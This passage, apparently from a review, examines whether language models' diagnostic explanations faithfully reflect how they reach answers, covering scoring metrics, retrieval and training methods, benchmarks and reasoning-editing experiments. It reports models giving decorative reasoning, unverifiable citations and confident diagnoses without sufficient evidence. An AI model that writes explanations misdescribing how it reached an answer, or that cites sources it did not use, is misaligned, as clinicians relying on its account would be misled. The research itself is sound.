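Suppose an explanation makes two supported claims and one contradictory claim, each with a match score of 0.8. The supported claims contribute 1.6 each and the contradictory one −0.8, so S is 2.4 and the score is about 0.92. If the model adds two more supported claims, such as "insomnia is a symptom of depression" and "fatigue is a symptom of depression", S rises to 5.6 and the score to above 0.99, even though the contradiction is still in the text. An explanation with no claims would score 0.5. In one set of results, the scores bunched near the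 top, with three quarters of the explanations above 0.94.

The Logic Consistency Score is meant to catch errors in the overall argument. Yuan and colleagues wrote each disorder's rule as a small program covering the symptom count, the core symptoms and the exclusions, then had a language model apply it step by step to the explanation. The grades are:

- 3 for fully correct logic and a correct conclusion
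- 2 for partly correct logic with a correct conclusion
- 1 for partly correct logic with an incorrect conclusion
- 0 for reasoning that contradicts the manual

The Diagnosis Confidence Score combines the two as λ × knowledge + (1 − λ) × logic/3.

Yuan and colleagues choose λ = 0.75, which gives the knowledge score most of the weight. An explanation that scored zero for logic could still reach a combined score of 0.75 if it contained enough true statements about DSM-5. In their example of a bad explanation, major depression is diagnosed from four symptoms, none of them a core symptom. The explanation scored 0.58 for knowledge and zero for logic. They report a combined score of 0.29, which is what λ = 0.5 would give, whereas λ = 0.75 would give 0.44.

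Correct diagnoses tend to score higher than incorrect ones, so a low score is a useful warning. But both parts compare the explanation only with the manual, not with the patient, so inventing one of the librarian's five symptoms would not lower the score.

### Retrieving the reasons

A system can also look up the relevant medical knowledge for each patient. *Towards Explainable Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SEKAD, which builds its own collection of reasons from published case reports. Each entry links one finding to one diagnosis and explains the link in a sentence. A language model drafts the sentence from medical texts, then checks it against different texts. In the paper's example, the model drafts the claim that poorly controlled high blood pressure causes dizziness. The system rejects this entry for the patient because a drug reference shows that blood pressure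 medication can also cause dizziness.

SEKAD searches this collection in two phases to diagnose a patient. It first uses the patient's findings to narrow down the possible diseases and picks one, then searches again for facts that support it. Only facts that match the patient's record go into the explanation. Much of the explanation is therefore evidence that the system collected after choosing a candidate, as in Dual-Inf. If the support looks weak, the system returns to the list of candidates and may choose another.

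Huang and colleagues tested SEKAD on DiReCT and swapped its collection for other sources of knowledge. The model (DeepSeek-V3) and the two phases stayed the same:

| Source of knowledge | Correct diagnosis | Explanation score (all observations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 0.185 |
| Textbooks, articles and Wikipedia | 0.611 | 0.233 |
| DiReCT's summaries of the guidelines | 0.653 | 0.255 |
| SEKAD's collection | 0.653 | 0.312 |
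| PrimeKG, a general medical knowledge graph | 0.694 | 0.198 |

(The top row comes from a separate ablation, where SEKAD's own explanation score was 0.295.)

This experiment compares results with and without criteria, and the guideline summaries seem to have improved both the diagnoses and the reasons. The evidence on diagnoses is limited, though. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/72, so the tests probably used 72 notes, and the guideline summaries would have led to correct diagnoses for only six more patients. The explanation scores vary more. PrimeKG gave the most correct diagnoses and almost the worst explanations, while SEKAD's collection and the guideline summaries tied on diagnoses but differed on explanations. How well a model's reasons match the physicians' is evidently a poor guide to how often its diagnoses are right.

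Huang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean this agreement with physicians' reasons, as DiReCT did. They also checked the explanations for 100 notes by hand and classed 27% of SEKAD's as correct, compared with 9% for ordinary chain of thought. SEKAD's most common fault, at 37%, was adding reasons that the physicians had not given. One of their examples of a faulty explanation contains a normal temperature, 98.1°F, followed by the claim that fever can be a response to heart failure.

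Retrieval works differently in an interview, where the system has to decide what to ask next. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, trained a small model to interview psychiatric patients and sort them into four groups: depression, anxiety, a mixture of the two, and other. After each reply, MIND updates a structured record of what the patient has reported, which criteria it has yet to check and which diagnoses remain possible. It adds relevant notes from a "reasoning bank", each linking a criterion to the kind of evidence that bears on it. The patients were simulated from 1,600 Chinese medical records.

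MIND put 69.0% of the simulated patients in the right group, against 60.2% for the best competing system. Li and colleagues ran a series of controls to find out where the difference came from, all with the same underlying model and the same main rewards:

- With only the raw conversation to go on, the model scored 63.4%.
- Pasting in the retrieved notes raised this to 66.0%.
- Arranging the notes under headings raised it to 66.7%.
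- Using the structured record both to choose questions and to calculate training rewards raised it to 68.2%.
- A fallback for repetitive or unproductive questions accounted for the rest.

So more than a third of the lead existed before the model saw any notes. Removing the reasoning bank from the finished system lowered performance by 3.3 points, the closest thing to an estimate of what the criteria contributed. That figure is probably too high, because the notes also contain material from earlier consultations.

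Removing the written thinking lowered accuracy the most, to 61.5%. The thinking apparently helps to produce the answer, as causal relevance requires, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of it matter. For example, restating the patient's complaints might improve a model's answer even if what it writes about duration has no effect.

During training, a language model also graded the plausibility of the thinking, based on how it organised symptoms, weighed alternatives and justified the next question. This grade had a weight of only 0.01, against 5.0 for a correct diagnosis, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.7 points. The method compares several attempts at the same case, so when all of them reach the same diagnosis, even a tiny reward can determine which attempt the model learns from.

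MIND also scored highest for "support faithfulness", at 8.3 out of 10 against 7.5 for the nearest rival. Another language model gave these scores by rating whether the output agrees with the patient's statements and the retrieved notes, so they are closer to a measure of patient match than of faithful reasoning. A better test would be to change "insomnia: reported" to "insomnia: denied" in the structured record and see whether the diagnosis changed. Li and colleagues hid whole fields of the record in one experiment, but they left testing the effect of errors in individual symptoms and criteria to future work.

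### Training on notes annotated with criteria

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* puts the criteria into the training examples. The researchers collected official criteria for 18 heart, liver and hormonal diseases. A group of cooperating language models marked the passages in hospital notes that met each criterion, and experts checked a sample. The researchers also removed some of this evidence from half the notes, so that the diagnosis was no longer certain. They trained four open models of 70 billion parameters on about 17,000 of the notes and called the resulting models ConfiDx.

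ConfiDx learns four tasks: naming the disease, citing the evidence for it, recognising when the evidence is insufficient, and identifying which criterion lacks support. Before training, the models named the right disease in 20% to 22% of the test notes, and training raised this by more than two thirds. The share of correct reasons in their explanations also rose, from 0.45 to about 0.64 for the weakest model and from 0.56 to about 0.71 for the strongest.

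The gains were smaller for six diseases that ConfiDx had not seen in training. It named the right one in 26% to 29% of cases, a relative improvement of 28% to 42% over the untrained models. If training had mainly taught the models to apply a disease's criteria, more of the benefit should have carried over to these diseases. The models probably learned, in part, what the 12 diseases in the training notes typically look like.

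The uncertainty task is the most revealing of the four. The untrained models recognised at most 6% of the notes with missing evidence, while ConfiDx recognised 59% to 66%. But when the models had to say what was missing, the average score rose only from about 0.02 for the untrained models to between 0.21 and 0.25 for ConfiDx. The two measures have slightly different denominators, but it seems that ConfiDx named the missing criterion in little more than a third of the cases it flagged. A model that flagged a note because it noticed an unmet criterion should be able to name that criterion more often. ConfiDx may instead have learned to recognise notes with passages removed. The automatic scoring may also have rejected some acceptable answers.

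Even with the criteria in the prompt, larger models often misjudged whether a case report contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. ConfiDx's developers gave five commercial or very large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the criteria and the correct diagnosis for 20 published case reports. The models only had to decide whether each report contained enough evidence, and they were right 45% to 65% of the time. ConfiDx scored 80% to 90%, though each report accounts for five percentage points.

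The study has no control that isolates the effect of the criteria. Unlike the untrained models, ConfiDx was trained on both the criteria and thousands of hospital notes with the correct diagnosis attached. The developers varied the amount and diversity of the training data and dropped one task at a time, and they report that every task contributed. Training another copy on the same notes and diagnoses, without the criteria, would have shown how much the criteria mattered.

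### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Training can also target the written steps directly. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, use guidelines that mostly concern cancer care. They define a decision flow as the series of conditions and actions that leads to a recommendation. Their model receives only the patient's case, not the guideline, and has to write a decision flow and then an answer.

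They trained the same model, Qwen3-14B, in several ways and measured how often it answered correctly and how well its reasoning followed the guideline:

| Training | Accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Examples of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Examples of correct answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

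Adding the flows to the training examples made the reasoning follow the guideline much more closely but made the answers considerably less accurate. A hospital that compared the models trained with and without the flows only by their explanations would choose the less accurate one.

Bhatt and Zitnik attribute this partly to what they call the path–answer gap. A valid path through a guideline may end at a test or an eligibility check when the question asks for something beyond that step, so a model can follow the path correctly and still answer wrongly. The result is hard to interpret as evidence about faithfulness. The model may have learned to write good flows that had little influence on its answers. Or the flows may have influenced the answers and made them wrong, in which case the less accurate model would be the more faithful one.

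Several flows can also justify the same answer, just as 227 combinations of symptoms qualify for a major depressive episode. For example, British and Brazilian guidelines recommend the same blood test for chest pain through different steps. GUIDER therefore samples four possible flows for each case during training and compares the model's flow with all of them. The reward is A + 0.2 × A × P, where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P measures agreement with the sampled flows, giving more weight to those that cover more of the guideline's steps. A correct answer with P = 0.5 gets a reward of 1.1, and a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its flow.

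This raised both accuracy and adherence, but it doesn't reward the model for basing its answer on its flow. A model that guessed correctly and then wrote a conventional justification would receive the full reward. P also depends on word overlap and has the usual weaknesses of such measures. The calculation discards any word or number of one or two characters, so "platelets below 50" and "platelets below 20" would count as identical.

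### Guidelines turned into programs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the vague wording of guidelines by using a language model to convert 841 guideline documents into 2,793 small programs. Each program takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended diagnosis, test or treatment. Running a program with different facts produces training questions with known answers, and a language model writes out the steps the program followed as the reasoning.

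Some of these questions are hypothetical. The model is given the guideline's recommendation for one set of facts, with one fact hidden, and has to work out what the recommendation would be if another fact changed. To do this, it must infer the hidden fact, make the change and apply the rule again. One program requires action when an intensive care unit reaches three times its usual capacity. Suppose no action is needed with 30 patients, the usual capacity is hidden, and the model has to decide whether 36 patients would require action. They would if the usual capacity is 12, but not if it is 13. Both capacities fit the original facts, so the question has no single answer. Shen and colleagues found this flaw when they audited their own data.

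Training on these questions raised the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 53.3% to 58.9% on four medical tests, three of them about diagnosis and one a licensing exam. Retrieving relevant guideline passages instead added only 0.8 points, and training on the guideline text itself lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. A closer control used the same questions and the same amount of training, but a language model worked out the answers by reading the guideline instead of running the program. Training on the programs' answers led to scores 2.2 points higher than the control on a set of published cases and 3.3 points higher on the licensing exam. Rewarding the model for explanations that agreed with the guidelines reduced its accuracy on all four tests, another sign that a model can give good explanations without giving good answers.

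The study also includes the closest thing to a faithfulness test in this group. Shen and colleagues took 100 cases from guidelines that the model had not trained on and had GPT-6.1 Sol edit each one in two ways. One edit changed a finding that should alter the recommendation, and the other changed one that should not. The models saw each version separately, with the guideline passage in the prompt.

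| Result (%) | Before training | Answers from reading the guideline | Answers from running the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation, all versions | 58.7 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Both right when the recommendation should change | 35 | 41 | 51 |
| Both right when it should stay the same | 47 | 52 | 59 |
| Correct recommendation with correct written grounds | 50–52 | 55–56 | 59–60 |

This is like changing the duration of the librarian's symptoms from three weeks to five days. Training with programs made the model noticeably better at responding to the facts that matter, but it still got both versions right in only about half of the pairs where the answer should change. GPT-6.1 Sol also supplied the reference answers, so models were marked wrong when they disagreed with its mistakes.

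The bottom row comes from two language models that judged whether each response named the decisive facts, applied the right rule and derived the right recommendation from them. Subtracting it from the top row gives the correct answers whose stated reasons were inadequate. These were 12% to 14% of correct answers both before and after training. The model gave more correct answers after training, but its correct answers were no more likely to come with the right reasons. As in the rheumatoid arthritis study, right answers with wrong reasons are only weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

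Physicians preferred the trained model's explanations to GPT-5's, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the 30 cases favoured their own model.

Their audit also found that a program can run without errors and still misstate the guideline. One guideline on urinary infections in children recommends taking the sample with a catheter if a reliable clean-catch sample (one collected midway through urination) isn't possible. The program for this rule could recommend both methods at once. A model that learned the program's version of the rule would give the same wrong advice, even if it explained exactly how it had applied the rule.

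## Checks on whether models match patients to criteria correctly

Shen and colleagues found the faults in their programs by comparing the programs with the original guidelines. Researchers have also checked models' work against rules, patients' records and cited sources in thousands of cases, though some graded only the models' answers.

### Disorders that look alike

*MentalBench* tests whether models can apply DSM-5 when two disorders resemble each other. Its developers worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn the criteria for 23 disorders into a graph. The entry for a depressive episode, for example, lists its symptoms, threshold and duration. Another 87 entries each cover a pair of disorders that are easy to confuse, and record what makes both diagnoses plausible and what decides between them. If a patient with depression also has some manic symptoms, the diagnosis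 could be major depressive disorder or bipolar I disorder, depending on whether the patient has ever had a full manic episode.

Three language models then wrote 24,750 cases from the graph:

- 1,725 complete charts in a clinician's words, with every criterion satisfied
- 3,450 accounts in the patient's own words, with fewer symptoms
- 6,525 accounts that leave two diagnoses open, because the deciding fact is missing
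- 13,050 accounts that include the deciding fact and so leave one diagnosis

In one example, a nurse has felt low for two months, smells something rotten that nobody else notices, and is convinced of having a special gift. The correct answer is schizophrenia in a version where the smell and the conviction are there every day, whatever the nurse's mood, and major depression with psychotic features in a version where they disappear on good days.

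The models picked from four disorders and gave only the letters, with no explanation. When a case involved a pair of similar disorders, they could pick more than one, and the answer had to match the correct set exactly. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 22 models:

| Model | Complete chart | Patient's account | Two diagnoses open | One diagnosis excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
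| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 91 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 90 | 22 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 88 | 35 | 60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94 | 83 | 53 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 84 | 53 | 9 |

The models' results on the charts hardly differ. On the harder cases, proprietary models tend to commit to one diagnosis even when two remain possible, and open models tend to keep a diagnosis that the account has ruled out. When only one diagnosis was correct, Gemma's answer included it 96% of the time, but nearly always with another diagnosis.

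A model could produce much of this pattern by giving the same kind of answer whatever the case says. If it always named both disorders in a pair, it would get every open case right and every settled case wrong. Such a habit can't fully explain Claude's 75% on the settled cases, because picking one of the two disorders at random would score about 50%. Claude evidently uses the deciding fact when the case includes it. Its 15% on the open cases suggests that it seldom detects when that fact is missing.

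The developers also reran the settled cases with an instruction to choose exactly one answer, and all the models they tried did much better. So the models can usually identify which disorder fits best, but they don't reliably rule out the other. The instruction also reveals that only one disorder applies, which a clinician has to work out.

The scores on open cases are harder to interpret because the prompt told models to decide whether a single diagnosis or several were "correct". A patient can't have both major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, so a model that took this instruction literally might reasonably name the more likely of the two, and the scoring would mark it wrong.

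Many of the cases also fall short of the criteria. The developers left out some symptoms to make the patients' accounts realistic, and in one of their examples the correct answer is major depressive disorder although the patient has only four of the nine symptoms. The nurse with constant symptoms is diagnosed with schizophrenia after two months, although DSM-5 requires six. All four options are disorders, so a model can't answer that the patient has none of them. A high score therefore means that a model picked the best-fitting disorder, which it could do without counting symptoms. The omissions may also explain why some models confused major depression with adjustment disorder, a reaction to stress that doesn't meet the full criteria for a depressive episode.

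### Notes that don't support a diagnosis

The newest models in *MentalBench* date from late 2025. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and let them decline to diagnose. The test used 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis. They agreed that 81% of the notes did and 9% did not, and a third psychiatrist decided the rest.

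Each model received the whole note and instructions to abstain unless the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had found insufficient. Prompts that stressed abstaining reduced premature diagnoses but also made models abstain when the evidence was sufficient.

Presacan and colleagues also showed the models the notes one section at a time, starting with the presenting symptoms. The models often gave a diagnosis before the psychiatrists thought one was possible, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those given on time. The models rarely asked for more information unless the prompt suggested it. The poor scores on *MentalBench*'s open cases are therefore probably not due only to how the questions were worded, and newer models seem to share the weakness.

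### Following a guideline's path

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, checked models' steps as well as their final decisions. They had GPT-5.2 turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into decision trees. Each route through a tree, from the first question to a decision, became a reference path, and GPT-5.2 wrote a patient case to fit it. They tested 16 models on 7,458 of the resulting 42,353 cases. The models were given the guideline, so the test measures how well they follow a rule rather than whether they remember it.

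To score the steps, GPT-5.4 mini first rates how well each step the model wrote matches each reference step. An algorithm then pairs the steps of the two paths in order, leaving none unpaired and keeping the total mismatch as small as possible. Suppose the reference path is to check the duration, count the symptoms and rule out thyroid disease, and the model writes only the duration and thyroid steps. Those two match perfectly, so their mismatch is 0. The symptom count has to be paired with one of the model's two steps, for a mismatch of 1, so the average mismatch over the three pairings is 33%. In a test with 200 pairs of paths, people agreed with this measure about which path was closer to the reference 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other.

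The models wrote out a complete path from a summary of the case in one setting. In the other, they interviewed a simulated patient, and their questions counted as the path. A lower path cost is better:

| Model | Written path: cost (%) | Written path: correct decision (%) | Interview: cost (%) | Interview: correct decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 63 | 67 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 75 | 56 | 45 |
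| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 76 | 64 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45 | 65 | 65 | 29 |

GPT-5.4's paths followed the guidelines most closely, but its answers were right less often than those of Qwen, whose paths strayed further. Bhatt and Zitnik found a similar gap between the quality of paths and the accuracy of answers when they trained a model on decision flows. Models that think at length before answering did no better either. Two Qwen models with a thinking mode made decisions about as accurately as the versions without one, but their path costs were about 50%, compared with 34% and 37%.

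The interviews are better evidence of how a model works than written paths are, because they record what the model did rather than its account of what it did. A model that never asks how long the symptoms have lasted can't be relying on the patient's answer. In one interview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out some of the guideline's steps, added others and reversed the order of some, but still reached the correct decision. If it had then written out the guideline's path as its explanation, every step might have been medically correct, but the explanation would have misdescribed the interview. Chen and colleagues did not compare the questions with a written explanation.

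A measure that depends on order can be too strict for a threshold rule. A diagnosis of depression, for example, is the same whether the doctor asks about sleep or appetite first.

### Stating a rule and applying it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, made the scoring easy to check. Physicians wrote 1,536 questions with 6,411 scoring points. They linked every point that contains a medical claim to a supporting passage in a guideline or textbook, and confirmed that the passage applied to the patient in the case.

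Ten models answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. On short cases that stated the clinical question and supplied the necessary facts, they earned between 29% and 66% of the points. On 365 real laboratory reports, where they had to spot the problem themselves, they earned 18% to 45%. The scores for the laboratory reports break down as follows:

| What the answer had to do | Average score | Range across models |
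|---|---|---|
| Pick out the relevant findings | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
| Calculate a clinical index or corrected value | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| State the applicable rule and name its source | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Apply the rule to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommend next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoid listed serious errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

The score for stating the rule understates how well the models did. Answers lost the points if they didn't name a source, but the prompts asked for an interpretation of the case and never for a source. The expected sources were mostly Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on an equivalent international guideline might also have lost the points.

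Every model scored higher for applying rules than for stating them. Evidently, the models often reached the conclusion that a rule supports but didn't mention the rule. A reader can't tell from such an answer whether the model used the rule or recognised a familiar pattern of results.

Longer answers also scored higher. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to vary the length of their answers, the score rose by about 0.058 per extra 1,000 characters. Applying a rule was also the hardest part to grade. The kappa between each physician's grades and a reference based on their colleagues' grades was only 0.48 to 0.69. No physicians took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

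### Checking the citations

A reader can also check whether a source the model cites exists. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, gave seven small open models 1,268 short descriptions of seizures, such as "clonic jerks of right arm", and asked which of seven brain regions the seizure probably started in. Some prompts also asked for reasoning and a source. The task did not include a checklist of diagnostic criteria.

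| Model | Answers that gave a source (%) | Sources that were verifiable (%) | Answers with a verifiable source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 43 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM-4 9B | 95 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 42 | 82 | 35 |
| Med42 8B | 22 | 93 | 20 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 13 | 93 | 12 |

(The right-hand column is the product of the other two.)

The four models that cited sources most often had the lowest rates of verifiable sources. Qwen and Phi-4 still gave the most answers with a verifiable source, because they gave some source nearly every time. Fewer than half of their citations were in the study's bibliography.

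"Verifiable" here means only that the source matched a curated bibliography. The check would reject a real paper missing from the bibliography and accept a listed paper that had nothing to do with the patient's seizure. A citation of DSM-5 would always pass a check like this, even if the model had misquoted the criterion.

When the prompt asked for reasoning, Gemma and Mistral were about equally accurate, scoring 48.6 and 49.8 out of 100, but only 3% of Gemma's sources were verifiable, compared with 82% of Mistral's. Gemma's unverifiable citations apparently did not make its answers much less accurate, which is what one would expect if it reached its answers first and added the citations afterward. However, this compares only two models, which differ in many other ways.

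### The same interview, different ratings

Psychiatry adopted explicit criteria partly because psychiatrists disagreed so much. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and came to different conclusions. Lin tested whether language models have a similar problem, using 189 interviews and the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Its eight items are the DSM-5 symptoms of depression other than thoughts of death. Each item scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is a positive screen.

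Eleven open models rated the participants from the interview transcripts. Lin combined each model with five wordings of the task and several ways of presenting and scoring the answers, for a total of 880 "raters". The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in the symptom totals, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Counting every component of the variation that involves participants raises their share to 31%.

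Some of these raters were poor, but good ones disagreed too. Lin measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a person with a positive screen gets a higher score than a person without one. Two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on about 40% of participants on average. In a typical set-up, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, at 0.81 and 0.80. Of 100 people, 30 of whom should screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

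Details with no medical meaning also mattered. Reversing the order of lettered answer options changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. A more substantive instruction, to rate only symptoms the person explicitly reported and treat the others as absent, lowered the share flagged by 27 points. An explanation that marks fatigue as "met" would not show whether the model had followed that instruction.

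The models rated each symptom in a separate prompt, yet the eight ratings for a person tended to rise and fall together. The median Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.91, and raters with higher values were no more accurate than the rest. Lin points out that a model can apply one general impression to all the symptoms, whether that impression is right or wrong. The guessing model in the librarian's case fills in its checklist in much the same way. But symptoms of depression do occur together, so the consistency doesn't prove that the models rated from a general impression.

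Recalibrating the raters with questionnaire results from 40 participants raised their accuracy from about 60% to 75% and halved the disagreement, although two raters still disagreed about one person in five. The main results held up in 86 further interviews. The largest of these models had about 21 billion parameters, and none of them wrote out their reasoning before answering, so current leading models may do better. Clinicians did not rate the transcripts, so we don't know how much they would have disagreed.

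### Justifications by models and by professionals

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) compared models' justifications with those of professionals. Six psychiatrists and psychotherapists and 16 models (some variants of the same model) read transcripts of seven life-story interviews in Polish. Three interviews were with people who had borderline personality disorder, three with people who had narcissistic personality disorder, and one with a healthy volunteer. The professionals and models gave a diagnosis, a severity rating and their confidence in each, and justified their decisions in up to 100 words. They didn't receive a list of criteria or of possible diagnoses.

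The professionals wrote briefly and sometimes noted that the transcript contained too little information. Their typical words included "patient", "others", "time" and "future". The models wrote long, confident justifications full of words like "persistent", "chronic", "rigid" and "patterns", wording closer to how a manual describes a personality disorder. The professionals marked 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while the models never marked a diagnosis as a guess or withheld one for lack of evidence.

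The two best models scored higher overall than the average professional (65% against 44%), but the models as a group recognised narcissistic personality disorder in only 3.5% of their attempts at those cases, against 33% for the professionals. The models still rated the severity of these cases correctly more often than the professionals did. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them less likely to call someone narcissistic. If so, a justification that mentioned only the patient's traits would leave out a critical influence on the diagnosis. Researchers could test this by replacing the word "narcissistic" with a neutral name and checking whether the models make the diagnosis more often.

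Llama 3.3 70B tied for third place on the diagnostic scores even though its justifications had broken grammar and words that don't exist in Polish. The response form put the diagnosis before the justification, so Llama could reach its answer without a readable argument. The researchers also compared versions of DeepSeek and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning. The two versions' justifications scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning for DeepSeek and 0.981 for Qwen, where 1 is identical, compared with an average of 0.935 between different models. Reasoning before answering evidently made little difference to the content of the justifications.

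Seven cases are too few to rank models against professionals, especially since the professionals barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.11 for the diagnosis).

### Correct matches and faithful explanations

A correct match doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, as the librarian's case showed. A model that diagnosed schizophrenia in *MentalBench*'s nurse only because of the strange smell could still cite the smell's persistence on good days. *MentalBench* includes both versions of the nurse, so a researcher could ask a model to explain its diagnosis of each and check whether the diagnosis changes when the cited fact does. The comparison would be imperfect because a language model wrote each version separately and other details differ too.

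A wrong match doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, as with the fatigue that a model inferred from the librarian's poor sleep. In Lin's study, an appetite rating that nothing in the interview supported would still count towards the total. A list of all eight ratings would therefore accurately show how the total came about, but not why the model rated appetite as it did.

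## Experiments that edit the case or the written reasoning

*MentalBench*'s two versions of the nurse differ in many details, so a changed diagnosis could have several causes. An editing experiment changes one thing, keeps the rest, and checks whether the model's answer and explanation respond. With the librarian, a researcher could try any of these:

- Delete the early waking from her note. Four symptoms remain, so a model that counts should withhold the diagnosis.
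- Leave the note alone, but mark insomnia as "not met" in the model's reasoning before it answers. The result should be the same if the model relies on what it has written.
- Shorten her symptoms to five days and add "her family doctor suspects depression". If the model still diagnoses depression, and would not have done so without the added line, its explanation should mention the doctor's opinion.

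Most tests of this kind go back to two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts and checked whether the explanations mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the written reasoning. Neither paper was about diagnosis. Three studies from 2026 applied the tests to medicine, mostly with exam questions, but none gave the models diagnostic criteria.

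### Editing the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter chat model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer without further reasoning. If the answer is the same with half the reasoning missing, the missing half probably didn't determine it. They also put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.

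The results varied widely between tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, and on algebra problems more than 60% of the time. Without reasoning, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. If so, a model's answer may depend less on the checklist in a textbook case of depression than in a borderline one.

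A model's answer can stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it, so some researchers measure probabilities instead. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, scores a step by removing it and everything after it:

score = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, earlier steps only)

Suppose a model gives the librarian's diagnosis a probability of 90% with its full checklist and 30% with the checklist cut off after two symptoms. The score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the probability only falls to 88%, the score is about 0.02, because the first two symptoms, or the note alone, were enough to produce nearly the same probability.

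*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest medical study of this kind. It tested 14 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on four sets of medical questions. Of its 30 kinds of edit, 13 alter the question and 17 alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing a number, swapping two steps or adding an irrelevant sentence.

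These edits hardly affected accuracy. The median change was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. Leaving out the reasoning also made little difference. The median open model was 0.4 points more accurate when it answered directly.

Accuracy is a blunt measure here, though. It stays the same if as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The study also reports how often individual answers changed:

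| Model | Answers that changed when an irrelevant sentence was added (%) | Answers that changed when the reasoning was cut short (%) | Change in accuracy, average of five edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1 | 17 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 11 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3 | 20 | 0.0 |
| Med42 8B | 5 | 23 | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 15 | 30 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 26 | −0.7 |

A sentence such as "Observe that the question uses standard notation" should not change a medical answer, so the first column of figures is a rough guide to how easily each model's answers change without good reason. Cutting the reasoning short changed many more answers. The reasoning therefore seems to have influenced a fair number of these models' answers without making them more accurate overall.

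The edits were also fairly mild. The question was always available to the model, so it could work out a missing step again. The rule for changing numbers picks any number in the text, which could be a blood pressure or the "2" in "Step 2". No edit to the reasoning changed a symptom from present to absent, the change that would matter most in a checklist of criteria.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning *decorative* if it does not drive the final answer, and *unfaithful* if it also misdescribes what did drive it. They don't claim to have shown that the reasoning is unfaithful. A checklist that a model fills in after guessing that the librarian is depressed is decorative, though it may still help a doctor check the diagnosis. It is also unfaithful if it presents the count of five as how the model reached the diagnosis.

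### Changing a clinical detail

The edits to the questions test something else: whether the reasoning keeps up with the case. Xu and colleagues changed the patient's age or sex, negated a phrase ("reports" became "does not report"), or reversed a word for severity. They then checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. These are the results for 10,615 edits across the 11 open models:

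| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The study's headline figure is 72.9%. In one example, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question asking which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

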